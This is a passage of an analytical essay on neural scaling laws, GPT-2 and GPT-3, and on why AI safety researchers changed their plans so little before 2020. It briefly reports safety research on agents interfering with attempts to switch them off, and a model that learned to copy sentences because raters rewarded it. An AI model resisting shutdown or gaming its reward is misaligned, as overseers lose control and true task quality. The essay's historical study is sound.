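As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this seems to contradict the exponents, since doubling the data cuts the loss by more than doubling the parameters does. But the data exponent describes a network that trains on a limited dataset until it stops improving. On a fixed compute budget, what matters is how quickly a network approaches its final loss. Kaplan and colleagues modelled this as

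loss = (constant/parameters)^0.076 + (constant/training steps)^0.76

The second term shrinks much faster than the first, so further training soon lowers the loss very little, and the compute is better used on a larger network. By this formula, reaching a given loss takes the least compute if training stops when the second term is a tenth of the first, which leaves the loss about 10% above the level it would reach with unlimited training. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" estimated that this takes 65% less compute than training a smaller network to within 2% of its own limit.

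### Should data or network size grow faster?

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that data had to grow more slowly than the network, and remarked that Baidu had found the opposite. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind later concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that the two should grow at the same rate.

These results partly answer different questions. The last column is calculated from each team's exponents.

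| Team | Question | Data needed for a network ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu, words | Which network does best on this dataset? | 19 to 28 times |
| Baidu, characters | Which network does best on this dataset? | 12 to 19 times |
| OpenAI | How much data does this network need to avoid overfitting? | 5.5 times |
| OpenAI | How should we divide this compute budget? | 2.3 times |
| DeepMind | How should we divide this compute budget? | about 10 times |

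Baidu's researchers had removed most regularization, so a network too large for its dataset could do worse than a smaller one, and each dataset had a best network size. OpenAI's researchers kept some regularization in their overfitting tests and stopped each run when the test loss stopped falling. Under those conditions, they expected larger networks always to do better, though beyond some size the gains on a given dataset would be small.

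"Data" also means different things in these results. OpenAI's compute rule is based on the number of tokens a network processes, assuming it processes each one only once. Baidu counted the tokens in the dataset, which a network could go through many times.

OpenAI and DeepMind both proposed rules for dividing a compute budget between network size and data, and the evidence favors DeepMind's rule. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 networks, most with more than 500 million parameters. In one experiment, they trained networks of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets and found the size with the lowest loss. The best size grew as compute to the power 0.49, and the amount of data as compute to the power 0.51. Two other methods gave similar results.

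DeepMind then trained a network called Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion and trained on 1.4 trillion. That gave Chinchilla 20 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than 2 for GPT-3. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. A single pair of large runs is limited evidence, but it agrees with the smaller experiments. The best ratio of tokens to parameters may depend on the text. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites a study in which the best ratio was lower for better data.

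### Why OpenAI's rule called for too little data

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule, which shrinks the training steps as a run proceeds. OpenAI had used the same schedule length for every network. Partway through a long schedule, the steps are still large, so the loss is higher than it would be in a run whose schedule ended at that point. Hoffmann and colleagues also noted that many of OpenAI's networks had under 100 million parameters.

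Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced the error to the small networks and to the way OpenAI counted parameters, which suggests that the schedule was not the main cause. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the numbers that represent each token in the vocabulary, because this gave cleaner curves.

Excluding embeddings changes the parameter count only slightly for a large network but greatly for a small one. One of OpenAI's small networks, with 2 layers and a width of 128, had about 400,000 parameters excluding embeddings, and its embeddings added another 6.4 million. In GPT-2's 48-layer design, embeddings added only 80 million to about 1.5 billion. Between these two networks, OpenAI's count rises about 3,750-fold, while the full count rises only about 225-fold.

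*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) also identifies uncounted computation in the last layer as a cause, along with the length of the warmup, the early part of training when the learning rate rises. Its experiments reproduced DeepMind's exponent without ever lowering the learning rate, as long as the researchers tuned the other settings.

Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their results contradicted each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten. There, their compute curve predicted a lower loss than their data curve allowed for so little text. They guessed that a network might have learned all the reliable information in text by that point. DeepMind's rule, that data should grow as compute to the power 0.5, suggests a simpler explanation. With data growing at that rate, OpenAI's data curve implies that loss falls as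 compute to the power −0.048. This is close to the compute curve's exponent of −0.050, so the conflict nearly disappears.

### What GPT-3 could do

GPT-3's loss stayed close to the trend that OpenAI had measured on much smaller networks, as Gwern pointed out in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. The extrapolation was impressive, but it covered only how well the network predicted text. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that smooth improvement in loss could hide sudden changes in ability, and said researchers still needed to check whether lower loss meant better performance on useful tasks.

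In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested whether GPT-3 could do a task after seeing a few examples in its prompt. For translation, the prompt might contain several English sentences with their French versions, followed by an untranslated English sentence. GPT-3 continues the text with a translation, and its parameters don't change. Most prompts had room for 10 to 100 examples, while fine-tuning usually took thousands.

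On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one, and 71.2% with as many as fit in its input. The last score matched or beat the best fine-tuned systems that also answered from memory. On Natural Questions, where GPT-2 had scored 4%, GPT-3 scored 14.6% with no examples and 29.9% with 64, according to Hoffmann and colleagues.

Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters. As the networks grew, their average score across 42 tests rose faster when they were given several examples than when they were given none, so larger networks were better at using the examples as well as at the tasks. GPT-3 could also do some three-digit arithmetic and unscramble words. It could use an invented word in a sentence after seeing a single definition, which Marcus had thought deep learning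 couldn't do.

GPT-2 had already shown a weak form of learning from the prompt. Brown and colleagues thought it "plausible" that this ability would improve with scale, as the loss had, and they built GPT-3 to find out. In the 2020 scaling results, larger transformers also gained more from the earlier part of a passage, which hinted at such an improvement. But nobody had a formula that predicted how well a network with 175 billion parameters would learn from its prompt. Gwern thought that even GPT-3's scores on standard language tests would not have led anyone to expect the range of things it could write.

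GPT-3's results were uneven, and it still did badly on some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence implies another. Some test questions had probably appeared in its training text, although Brown and colleagues found that this made little difference to most scores. They also left open whether GPT-3 was learning new tasks from the prompt or recognizing tasks from its training. Either way, a user could now give it a task by writing a few examples, without retraining it.

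### Did Baidu discover scaling laws first?

Baidu published power laws for neural networks more than two years before OpenAI's 2020 paper, though it wasn't the first to find one. People have argued publicly about whether Baidu deserves the credit usually given to OpenAI, as in the news report *Did China’s Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?*

In 2017, Hestness and colleagues credited Banko and Brill's language experiments and Deep Speech 2 with finding power laws earlier, and claimed only to be the first to measure how error and network size scale across a broad range of fields. They also estimated that the size of two of Banko and Brill's models had grown in proportion to the amount of data raised to the power 0.72, close to the exponent they found for their own word models.

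Rosenfeld and colleagues cite three more studies from 2015 to 2018 that found power laws in data size. They considered Baidu's work the most relevant to their own, but claimed to be the first with a single formula covering both data and network size. That claim has become more important since 2022, because one of DeepMind's three methods fits a formula with the same basic form as theirs.

Kaplan and colleagues described Baidu's 2017 paper and its 2019 sequel as perhaps the closest work to their own. They acknowledged that Rosenfeld's paper made similar predictions, but said it appeared after they had finished their work. Rosenfeld's paper came out four months before theirs, so the two groups may well have developed their formulas independently.

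OpenAI has the best claim to credit for the compute curve, which Baidu could have estimated but didn't measure. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) credits Baidu and then OpenAI with showing that loss follows power laws in data, parameters and compute. That is accurate for the two papers together but gives Baidu too much credit for the compute result.

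## How much notice did AI safety researchers take at the time?

Safety researchers wrote about OpenAI's compute trend within days and about GPT-2 within about a week. The head of OpenAI's safety team had helped produce both. Baidu's learning curves attracted much less attention. Of this evidence, only GPT-2 started much public argument among people who worked on AI safety.

AI safety researchers held most of their public discussions on LessWrong, a site about reasoning and AI, and on two related sites, the Alignment Forum for technical safety research and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum.

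### Who read the Baidu paper?

Engineers and investors noticed the work of Hestness and colleagues early. In March 2018 Adrian Colyer, who summarized computer-science papers on his blog, called it "a really wonderful study" and thought it could even affect company strategy. He had come across it in a review of the quarter's AI news by Nathan Benaich, an investor.

There is no known discussion of the paper on the safety forums before 2020. That is fairly weak evidence of neglect, since a passing mention in a comment is easy to miss and people often read papers without writing about them. At least one prominent safety researcher, Dario Amodei, knew the work, because he cited it in a December 2018 paper on batch sizes, written with McCandlish and Kaplan.

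### The compute trend

AI Impacts quoted OpenAI's "AI and Compute" on its site a day after the analysis appeared, and noted that it had not verified the calculations. Four days later, Shah (2018) included the analysis in the week's highlights in *The Alignment Newsletter #7*. Rohin Shah, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had started the newsletter that April to summarize new safety research.

Shah wrote that he had known compute was growing fast, but he called doubling every 3.5 months for six years "huge" and saw no reason to expect it to stop. He wondered what reinforcement learning could do with as much compute as AlphaGo. In the same issue, he doubted that existing AI could put large numbers of people out of work, because "we are barely able to get machines to do anything in the real world".

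Ryan Carey and Ben Garfinkel, both research fellows at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined the trend in more depth. Carey published an estimate of how long it could last in July, and Garfinkel published a pessimistic reading of it in December. Shah covered Garfinkel's post that Christmas in *Alignment Newsletter 38*. He thought the trend should slightly lengthen the timelines of people who extrapolate from recent progress, but shorten those of people who start from a fixed compute requirement, such as an estimate of the brain's computing power.

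The Christmas issue also covers a post by a writer called Kythe, who argued that compute might not be what drives progress. Researchers often ignored known ways to train faster, and many looked for good settings by trying every combination on a grid, which wastes compute. If compute were scarce, they would presumably have been more careful with it. Shah replied that most academics expected progress to come from new ideas, which usually don't take much compute to test. Their wastefulness was therefore evidence of what they believed rather than of what larger runs could do. He added that ImageNet had become a small problem, needing about 10,000 times less compute than AlphaGo.

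*On AI and Compute*, a LessWrong post from March 2019, disputes Garfinkel's conclusion using a simple formula:

capability = compute × algorithms

Suppose AI systems had used 100 times as much compute as people thought. If people had judged the systems' capability correctly, the algorithms must be 100 times worse than people had believed. But if nobody could measure capability precisely, the systems might instead be somewhat more capable than they looked. The post's author concedes that the first conclusion is probably the right default, but denies that it should make anyone more pessimistic about when human-level AI will arrive.

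The author also used lower estimates of the brain's computation than Carey did. With these, if the trend continued, it would take less than a year for the largest training run to match 18 years of brain activity. In a footnote, the author considers whether existing algorithms with more compute might be enough, in which case human-level AI could be months away. The author writes that this "completely violates my intuitions of AI progress" but calls it a legitimate position.

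One reader replied that extrapolating from progress was more trustworthy than forecasting from compute alone. The author answered that it was hard to judge progress any better than by saying "GPT-2 impressed me a lot more than AlphaStar" (DeepMind's StarCraft program).

### How much discussion followed?

Votes and comments on LessWrong give a rough measure of how much notice researchers took. The newsletter figures come from a 2025 copy of the index to Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* (2018), so they include anything readers added later.

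| Post on LessWrong | Date | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter 7, with "AI and Compute" as a highlight | May 2018 | 8 | 0 |
| Link to an article on AI by Henry Kissinger | May 2018 | 17 | 12 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's critique of a safety proposal by Paul Christiano | May 2018 | 124 | 54 |
| Newsletter 38, with Garfinkel's post as a highlight | December 2018 | 9 | 0 |
| Newsletter 46, with GPT-2 as a highlight | February 2019 | 12 | 0 |
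| Newsletter 87, on what might happen as deep learning scales further | February 2020 | 28 | 0 |

Nobody posted OpenAI's compute analysis separately on LessWrong in the five days after it appeared, although someone did post the Kissinger article.

These figures make the evidence look more neglected than it was. 33 of the newsletter's first 46 issues have no comments, whatever their subject, and subscribers could read it by email. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was also arguing with Christiano about how to make systems built from large neural networks safe. The people who left 54 comments on his post were discussing the technology that OpenAI had measured, even if not the measurement itself.

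Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" got a mixed reception. "On AI and Compute" cited it in a footnote the month it came out, and someone linked to it on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. One reader there objected that Go programs had improved partly by searching more selectively, which didn't fit Sutton's account of search winning through scale. Another replied that it had been far from obvious that a program without hand-written chess knowledge could beat traditional chess programs. A later comment called the essay perhaps the most important lesson of the 2010s, but it came from LessWrong's review of its 2019 posts. That review took place at the end of 2020, after GPT-3, so the comment is poor evidence of what readers thought in 2019.

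### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, but at first released only the smallest version. It said people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam and abuse. It released a larger version in May and a still larger one in August, the same month that two graduate students released their own full-sized copy. OpenAI released the full model in November and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

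Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that withholding a model was unusual for researchers but in line with OpenAI's charter, and that people had argued about it on Twitter for days. The argument was mostly about what people might do with the existing model, and much less about what a larger one might be able to do.

Shah was more interested in the second question. He had expected GPT-2's abilities to require more than a tenfold increase in data and model size. He thought the results lent "a lot of support" to the hypothesis that unsupervised learning, with enough compute and varied data, can lead to generally capable AI. This is close to the scaling hypothesis, and he wrote it more than a year before GPT-3. He also took the results as some evidence that AI would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince people in conversation that it is human, before it became generally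 intelligent.

He referred readers to a longer version of the argument by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog, Slate Star Codex, was popular with people interested in AI safety. In "GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence" (February 2019), Alexander pointed to the skills GPT-2 had picked up just by learning to predict text. He thought the brain might also acquire many of its abilities by learning to predict, so a better predictor could be a more general intelligence. His claims for GPT-2 itself were modest. (Roughly) Daily's *By far, the greatest danger of Artificial Intelligence* quotes him as writing that "a brain running at 5% capacity is about as good as the best AI" of 2019.

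Sarah Constantin, also widely read in the same circles, was less impressed. In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019), she went line by line through OpenAI's best-known sample, a news story about unicorns. The story gives the animals one horn and then four. It names them "Ovid's Unicorn" after their distinctive horn, although Ovid has nothing to do with horns, and it suggests that unicorns came from humans breeding with unicorns. A reader who skims can easily miss these errors. Her examples show that GPT-2 wrote fluently but contradicted itself and got facts wrong. They can't show whether a larger model would make fewer such mistakes.

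### OpenAI's own safety staff

Some of the evidence came from safety researchers. *OpenAI*, Software Engineering Daily's notice for a June 2018 interview, describes Amodei as the leader of OpenAI's AI safety team. He co-wrote "AI and Compute", the batch-size paper, the GPT-2 paper and the 2020 scaling laws paper.

In September 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI, including Amodei and Christiano, published "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences". They asked people to choose the best of several texts written by GPT-2 and trained a second network to predict those choices. They then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-2 to write text that the second network would score highly. Only a few thousand comparisons were needed to make its writing more cheerful or more descriptive. The method worked less well for summaries, because the model learned mostly to copy sentences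 from the article, and the people comparing the summaries tended to reward this.

By late 2019, a group of safety researchers had measured scaling, helped to build one of the largest language models and begun experiments on controlling it, so the field did not entirely ignore scale. But these researchers were few, and they worked at a company that had already chosen to pursue large models. Although they were on its safety team, not all of their work was safety research, since the batch-size paper and GPT-2 were just as useful for building more powerful AI.

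### What kind of AI were researchers preparing for?

The best measure of what AI researchers in general expected is a 2016 survey by Katja Grace of AI Impacts and colleagues, "When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?" (2017). They contacted everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 people, about a fifth, replied. Together, the respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. They expected AI to write a good high-school essay by about 2026 and a bestselling book by about 2049.

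These answers depended heavily on the wording. Grace and colleagues asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation. That should happen no later than machines being able to do every task, but the estimate was about 120 years. The survey covered machine-learning researchers in general, and safety researchers may well have expected AI sooner. Still, it shows that someone who planned in 2017 for general AI several decades away was in line with expert opinion.

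Christiano had already argued in "Prosaic AI Alignment" (2016) that researchers might build general AI out of roughly the techniques they already had, such as large neural networks and reinforcement learning, without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He claimed only that this was plausible enough to prepare for. Researchers might get little warning if it happened, and they could start preparing immediately because early versions of the technology already existed. He wrote the essay a year before the Baidu paper and didn't rely on any scaling result. His own program, iterated amplification, trains a network to imitate a person who can consult copies of the network, then repeats the process with the improved network.

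MIRI took a very different approach. It worked mainly on agent foundations, mathematical research on ideal reasoning and goals that was meant to apply to advanced AI whatever its design. In "2018 Update: Our New Research Directions", published that November, its director, Nate Soares, announced additional work that MIRI would mostly keep private. One aim was to find new foundations for optimization that would be easier to understand and align than the gradient descent used in deep learning. Soares wanted an alternative because he thought deep learning systems would be very hard to understand well enough to make safe. More evidence that deep learning would keep improving could therefore make MIRI's work seem more urgent without changing its direction.

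A third large group studied reinforcement-learning agents. DeepMind's "AI Safety Gridworlds" (2017), for example, tested whether agents in small, maze-like worlds would cause harmful side effects or interfere with attempts to switch them off. Shah gave each issue of his newsletter a title from issue 54 onward. Of the 48 titles before the issue on GPT-3, six mention rewards or preferences and one mentions deep learning at larger scale. This count is crude, since each title describes only one or two items, but it is consistent with the contents of the issues.

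Many of these researchers wanted an AI to work out people's goals from their behavior, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. People make mistakes, so the AI has to distinguish what they want from what they do. In Alignment Newsletter 46, Shah summarizes an example by Stuart Armstrong. A person will pay $1 or $3 for the same bar of chocolate depending on whether someone has first mentioned a price of one cent or $100, and will also pay $1 or $3 depending on whether the bar contains nuts. Most people would call the first difference a bias and the second a preference, but an AI can't tell which is which from the choices alone. Armstrong proposed giving the AI explicit assumptions about how people think. Shah instead expected a solution to come from training a model that "implicitly knows how to think about human preferences". He commented on GPT-2 in the same issue, but didn't suggest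 that a language model might be such a model.

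## Why did the evidence change so few safety plans before GPT-3?

When GPT-3 appeared in May 2020, safety researchers had known about the compute trend OpenAI reported for two years and about GPT-2 for fifteen months. A few of them, mostly at OpenAI, had started training language models on human preferences. Most of the others were still working on agent foundations or reinforcement learning.

There are at least seven explanations, and more than one can be true. Each implies something about who should have changed plans and when, so each can be roughly checked against the record. People wrote much of the testimony from memory, after they knew that scale had worked, so it deserves less weight than what they wrote at the time.

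### Few safety researchers read the Baidu paper

The Baidu team wrote for engineers and recommended using learning curves to find bugs, set budgets and design chips. Even *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern's long collection of evidence for scale, mentions the Baidu paper only in passing, as an example of important research from a Chinese company.

If this were the main explanation, researchers who learned about scaling from other sources should have changed their plans, but most didn't. The compute trend and GPT-2 both reached the safety forums within days, but the work there went on much as before.

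The paper's obscurity may still have prevented better forecasts. In 2018, someone could have combined Baidu's measured returns with OpenAI's compute trend to make a much better forecast than the trend alone allowed, but there is no sign that anyone on the forums did.

### A falling loss did not show what a model could do

If this explanation is right, we would expect researchers to have responded to what models wrote and ignored the scaling curves. That fits the record fairly well, since GPT-2's unicorn story started arguments and Baidu's scaling plots never started the same kind of argument.

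*The Scaling Hypothesis* describes roughly what a language model has learned at each level of loss. The loss figures are Gwern's estimates, in bits per character.

| Loss | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing yet, so it guesses at random |
| About 5 | How common each letter is, and where spaces go |
| 3 to 4 | Which words exist |
| Under 3 | Which words tend to appear together |
| About 2 | Enough about word order for some sentences to make sense |
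| 1 to 2 | How to sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | As much as a person knows when predicting text |

Most of the improvement in a language model's loss comes from spelling and vocabulary. In Gwern's example, a model has to choose between "he" and "she" in "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream." Guessing at random adds one bit to the loss. The sentence has 73 characters, so a model that predicts the pronoun perfectly has a loss only about 0.014 bits per character lower than one that guesses. Keeping track of whether someone in a story is still alive lowers the loss by far less. A researcher looking at a loss curve in 2017 could easily have mistaken these small improvements, which mattered most, for rounding error.

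Gwern estimates that GPT-3 roughly halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second seems to be in nats. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, so the loss fell by only about a quarter. This strengthens his point, because the new ability to pick up tasks from a few examples came with a smaller drop in loss than he estimated.

People who used these models constantly were still arguing about this 18 months after GPT-3. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, nostalgebraist (2021) doubted that further falls in loss would make models smarter fast enough to matter. A reader called janus replied with the example of a 100-token task that a single bad token ruins. A model that gets each token right 90% of the time will complete about one attempt in 38,000. At 99% it completes 37% of them, and at 99.9% it completes 90%. Steady progress on single tokens can therefore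 look like a skill appearing suddenly.

nostalgebraist hadn't thought of this argument, but pointed out that ordinary writing also takes many tokens and improves gradually. An odd choice of word weakens a paragraph without ruining it. The jump should appear only in tasks with little tolerance for error, and only while the success rate per token is passing through the right range. A loss curve doesn't tell anyone which tasks those are.

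Even after GPT-3 was finished, its abilities were hard to assess because its performance depended on the prompt. janus found that it sorted lists of five whole numbers correctly 28% of the time with a plain description of the task, 50% with ten examples, and 76% with a prompt that looked like programming documentation.

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* puts the change at GPT-3, when the text was plainly better and the improvement was no longer just in "a dry technical metric". This explanation accounts well for the silence about Baidu's work but only partly for the small response to GPT-2. Few plans changed in 2019, even though GPT-2's text was also much better than anything before it. People also didn't need a list of future abilities to start preparing, since Christiano had argued for work on existing techniques in 2016, before these scaling curves were available.

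### The trend looked too expensive to last

A commenter on Joe Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) remembers "at least a few people" making this argument between about 2018 and 2021:

1. OpenAI says that training compute doubles every 3.4 months.
2. If that continues, training runs will cost around $1 trillion by 2025.
3. The trend therefore can't last beyond 2025, and unless general AI arrives before then, an AI winter will soon follow.

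If many safety researchers believed this, those who took the compute figures most seriously should have become less worried about the near future. They would also have had good reason to prefer slow, theoretical work.

The second step roughly follows from estimates people had in 2018. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, which is five tenfold increases short of $1 trillion. If the cost rose tenfold every 1.05 to 1.3 years from late 2017, it would reach $1 trillion between early 2023 and spring 2024.

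The first step turned out to be wrong, because growth was already slowing when OpenAI published its figure. The commenter gives a later doubling time of 6 to 10 months and adds that OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws underestimated the returns to compute. The third step was weak even if the first two were right, because companies that can't increase compute elevenfold a year may still increase it fivefold, which is roughly what they did.

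The argument also does not rule out general AI arriving before the money runs out. Developers would then have to build it within about seven years, probably with methods close to the existing ones. A safety researcher who accepted every step of the argument should still have wanted some colleagues to prepare for that.

Carey thought the trend might soon supply enough compute for general AI, but he also gave a reason to expect a longer wait. AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero were about five years apart, and he suggested asking whether general AI was as close to AlphaGo Zero as AlphaGo Zero had been to AlexNet. Anyone who thought general AI was further off than that should expect it to take more than six years. The test is sensible, but the answer depends almost entirely on how impressive each system feels.

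Garfinkel also discounted the trend because OpenAI's figures described only the best-funded projects. If progress depended on what a typical talented researcher could afford, the figures implied little about the future. *On AI and Compute* answered the pessimists by estimating that AlphaZero's computing power was about that of a blackbird's brain. Advances nearer the human level might therefore be far more impressive than earlier ones.

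Some people did make the cost argument, but there is little evidence that it kept safety plans from changing. The commenter remembers only a few people making it, and people still made it after GPT-3. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, later wrote that the growth in compute could not continue for long and that a slowdown "may have already begun." Its cost projections assumed that compute would keep doubling every 3.4 months and never get cheaper, so they are closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

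### Some safety work aimed to hold for any design

MIRI's agent foundations researchers didn't expect their results to depend on how anyone built advanced AI. If this explanation is right, evidence about neural networks would have changed the plans of people who studied particular designs, but not the plans of these researchers.

The case for worrying about AI is much older than deep learning. One forum writer traces it through Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, and notes that Open Philanthropy, a major funder of safety research, began serious work on AI in 2016, three years before GPT-2. People who had accepted the case on general grounds didn't need a learning curve to confirm it.

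In a 2020 discussion of GPT-3, one participant listed reasons why a researcher might stay with such work even after hearing the evidence:

- They think AI built with existing methods is almost impossible to make safe, so they work for the case in which it takes longer and comes from something else.
- Retraining would make them much less productive for a long time.
- They consider it less likely that existing methods will lead to general AI.
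- They can't find a well-defined project on existing methods to join.

The second reason could keep researchers from switching even if they thought existing methods would probably lead to general AI. Suppose switching from theory to neural networks cuts a researcher's output to 60%, and that each kind of work is useful only if its own assumption about AI proves right. If p is the probability that existing methods lead to general AI, switching is worth 0.6 × p and staying is worth 1 − p, so switching is better only if p is above 62.5%. Amodei, who had better evidence than almost anyone, recalls being at about 50% in 2019. If theory would still be half as useful in a world of neural networks, the threshold rises to about 91%.

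However, the calculation ignores what other researchers were working on. Very few people were studying how to make large language models safe, so an extra person there might have achieved more than an extra theorist. If that made the work twice as valuable, the threshold in the first case would fall to about 45%.

The second half of the prediction fits the evidence poorly. Researchers at DeepMind and Berkeley worked on deep learning agents, so their designs weren't general. Yet most of them still focused on rewards and games rather than language models, the form of deep learning that succeeded, probably because reinforcement learning still looked like the main route to general AI. OpenAI thought so too until GPT-1.

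Safety work said to cover every AI design can also apply to fewer designs than claimed. Another participant in the 2020 discussion complained that much safety work would help make "a hypothetical kind of AI safe" and did little for the systems companies were building. A theorem about ideal reasoners is useful for a language model only if the model resembles an ideal reasoner, which was never certain.

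### Doubts about neural networks

Some safety researchers may not have believed that neural networks would lead to general intelligence. If so, they should have changed their minds when a model passed the limit they expected.

In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Eliezer Yudkowsky recalled saying that "just stacking more layers of transformers" would not get all the way to general AI. He said GPT-4 had gone further than he thought the approach could, and agreed that his intuition had been wrong.

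A critic on LessWrong, a self-described connectivist (a believer in large brain-like networks), accused Yudkowsky, MIRI and the site of "groupthink" against neural networks. He said some people on the site still took their beliefs about AI from Yudkowsky's old essays instead of from the deep learning literature. His own view had changed sometime between 2010 and 2014. Researchers had long assumed that gradient descent would get stuck in poor solutions, but he came to think that it mostly doesn't in large networks.

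Yudkowsky's defenders answer that he never thought neural networks couldn't work. Gwern, who disagreed with him about scale, had always understood him to believe that they might work someday and would be dangerous if they did. Neural networks had already gone through several waves of enthusiasm and failure, and someone could doubt that the latest wave would lead from AlphaGo to general AI without rejecting networks altogether. The critic replied that preferring safer methods is little use if those methods never had a chance of working.

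The defenders are probably right about what Yudkowsky believed. His doubts about transformers didn't lead him to think general AI was far off. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher, had estimated timelines by comparing computers with brains. By his own later summary, Yudkowsky replied that neither of them knew when general AI would come, but that her timelines were too long.

The critic has the stronger argument about reading habits. Gwern says he got scaling right because he followed the research more closely and kept a list of cases in which larger networks worked better. He doesn't claim special insight, and anyone on the site could have done the same.

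Yudkowsky named GPT-4 as the model that passed his limit, so he may not have seen the results up to 2020 as a refutation of his view. This explanation doesn't apply to the many safety researchers who trained neural networks every day.

### Believers had reasons to keep quiet

If scale was going to work, publicizing this might start a race. *Just Pivot to AI*, a forum post written after ChatGPT's release, calls the scaling hypothesis a "Thielian secret", after the investor Peter Thiel's idea of an important truth that few people believe. The writer remembers thinking that anything likely to convince more people was extremely risky and unethical, and told others not to work on AI at all until shortly before the post.

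Besides people's recollections, there is also a written exchange from 2020. Gwern argued that OpenAI's rivals lacked the conviction to copy GPT-3, and a reader worried about his comment getting much attention because it made a persuasive case for competing with OpenAI. Another reader answered that any technology executive could see a competitor's new product and wonder why their own company didn't have one.

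Secrecy was not the main cause, because the evidence was not hard to find. OpenAI published its analysis of compute trends, its work on batch sizes, its GPT-2 paper and its scaling laws. It withheld the full GPT-2 model for nine months, but it published the claim that larger models were better. *Just Pivot to AI* concedes that the proof was public all along.

Discretion could still explain some of the public silence outside the laboratories, but it is almost impossible to tell how much, because nobody can count the posts that people decided not to write. MIRI had a policy of keeping its new research private, so its plans could also have changed more than the public record shows.

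Where believers in scaling worked may have mattered more than what they said. Carlsmith, who was at the Future of Humanity Institute in 2017 and 2018, remembers knowing people "who really saw it; who really bet." Several of the people best documented as betting on scaling were at OpenAI, where they could act on their views without first persuading the rest of the field.

### Doubt was reasonable at the time

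Even researchers who measured the curves were unsure that progress would continue, so outsiders could hardly have been expected to be sure of it. In a company history that *Just Pivot to AI* quotes, Anthropic recalls that several of its founders, who developed scaling laws in 2019, thought it possible then that logical reasoning, speed of learning, transfer between tasks or long-term memory would be "walls" that slowed or stopped progress.

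*The Scaling Hypothesis* gives other reasons why the argument for language models had never convinced Gwern before. A model with a low enough loss would have to be intelligent, but that didn't prove anyone could reach such a loss. Reaching it might take more text than exists. The model might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason, or it might need a completely different design. He knows of nobody who predicted, with numbers, that the breakthrough would come where it did.

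It was reasonable to worry that the gains from scale depended on a model's design. Baidu's language curves came from recurrent networks. A commenter in a later discussion guessed that if OpenAI had spent $10 million on a recurrent version of GPT-3, the project would have failed. Gwern wrote in an essay that recurrent networks probably would have worked, but at much greater expense. Gundlach and colleagues later found that the gap between LSTMs and transformers widens with scale, which favors the commenter's guess. Someone who trusted Baidu's curves in 2017 could therefore have been right about scale and still failed by choosing a recurrent network.

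Another commenter argues that for every Moravec or Shane Legg who forecast the future well, dozens didn't, and that in hindsight we remember the ones who were right. This commenter thinks an impartial reader of Baidu's results should have changed their mind only moderately.

The evidence seems to have justified only a moderate change in belief, but even that should have affected what the field worked on. One researcher who thought scaling had a 20% chance of working might reasonably have done nothing about it, but if a hundred researchers all thought so, more than a handful of them should have been working on large language models.

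Carlsmith explains that a consistent person's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. So the chance that they will later become x times as confident is at most 1 in x.

A hypothetical researcher in 2019 might give a 10% chance that scaled-up deep learning will produce general AI within 20 years, but say 40% after seeing a model like GPT-3. These estimates are consistent only if the researcher thinks there is at most a 25% chance of seeing such a model. If GPT-2 has persuaded them that this chance is 50%, their estimate for general AI should already be at least 20%.

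Carlsmith made this kind of mistake himself. He once put the risk of catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the dangerous sort of system would exist by then at 65%. Together these imply a risk of only about 8% if the systems did arrive. When he imagined facing one, he realized he would be much more frightened than an 8% risk would suggest.

His memoir also suggests an explanation that isn't among the seven. He recalls accepting the argument intellectually and having no particular reason to expect the curves to bend, yet part of him was still surprised when he tried the language models of 2022 and 2023. Many people he met in the field could also repeat the argument without feeling that it described something that was going to happen.

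This explanation fits the order of events better than most of the others. GPT-2 influenced people more than Baidu's curves had, and ChatGPT influenced far more people than GPT-3, although the published evidence for scale was strong well before ChatGPT. But the explanation is one person's recollection, and it doesn't explain why Christiano and his colleagues acted so much earlier.

### Were people wrong for good reasons or bad ones?

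In 2020 Gwern asked whether the people who had dismissed scaling were "wrong for the right reasons" or for the wrong ones. He compared them with the ancient Greeks who denied that the Earth goes around the Sun. If the Earth moved, the nearer stars should have appeared to shift during the year, but nobody saw this shift because it is too small for the naked eye.

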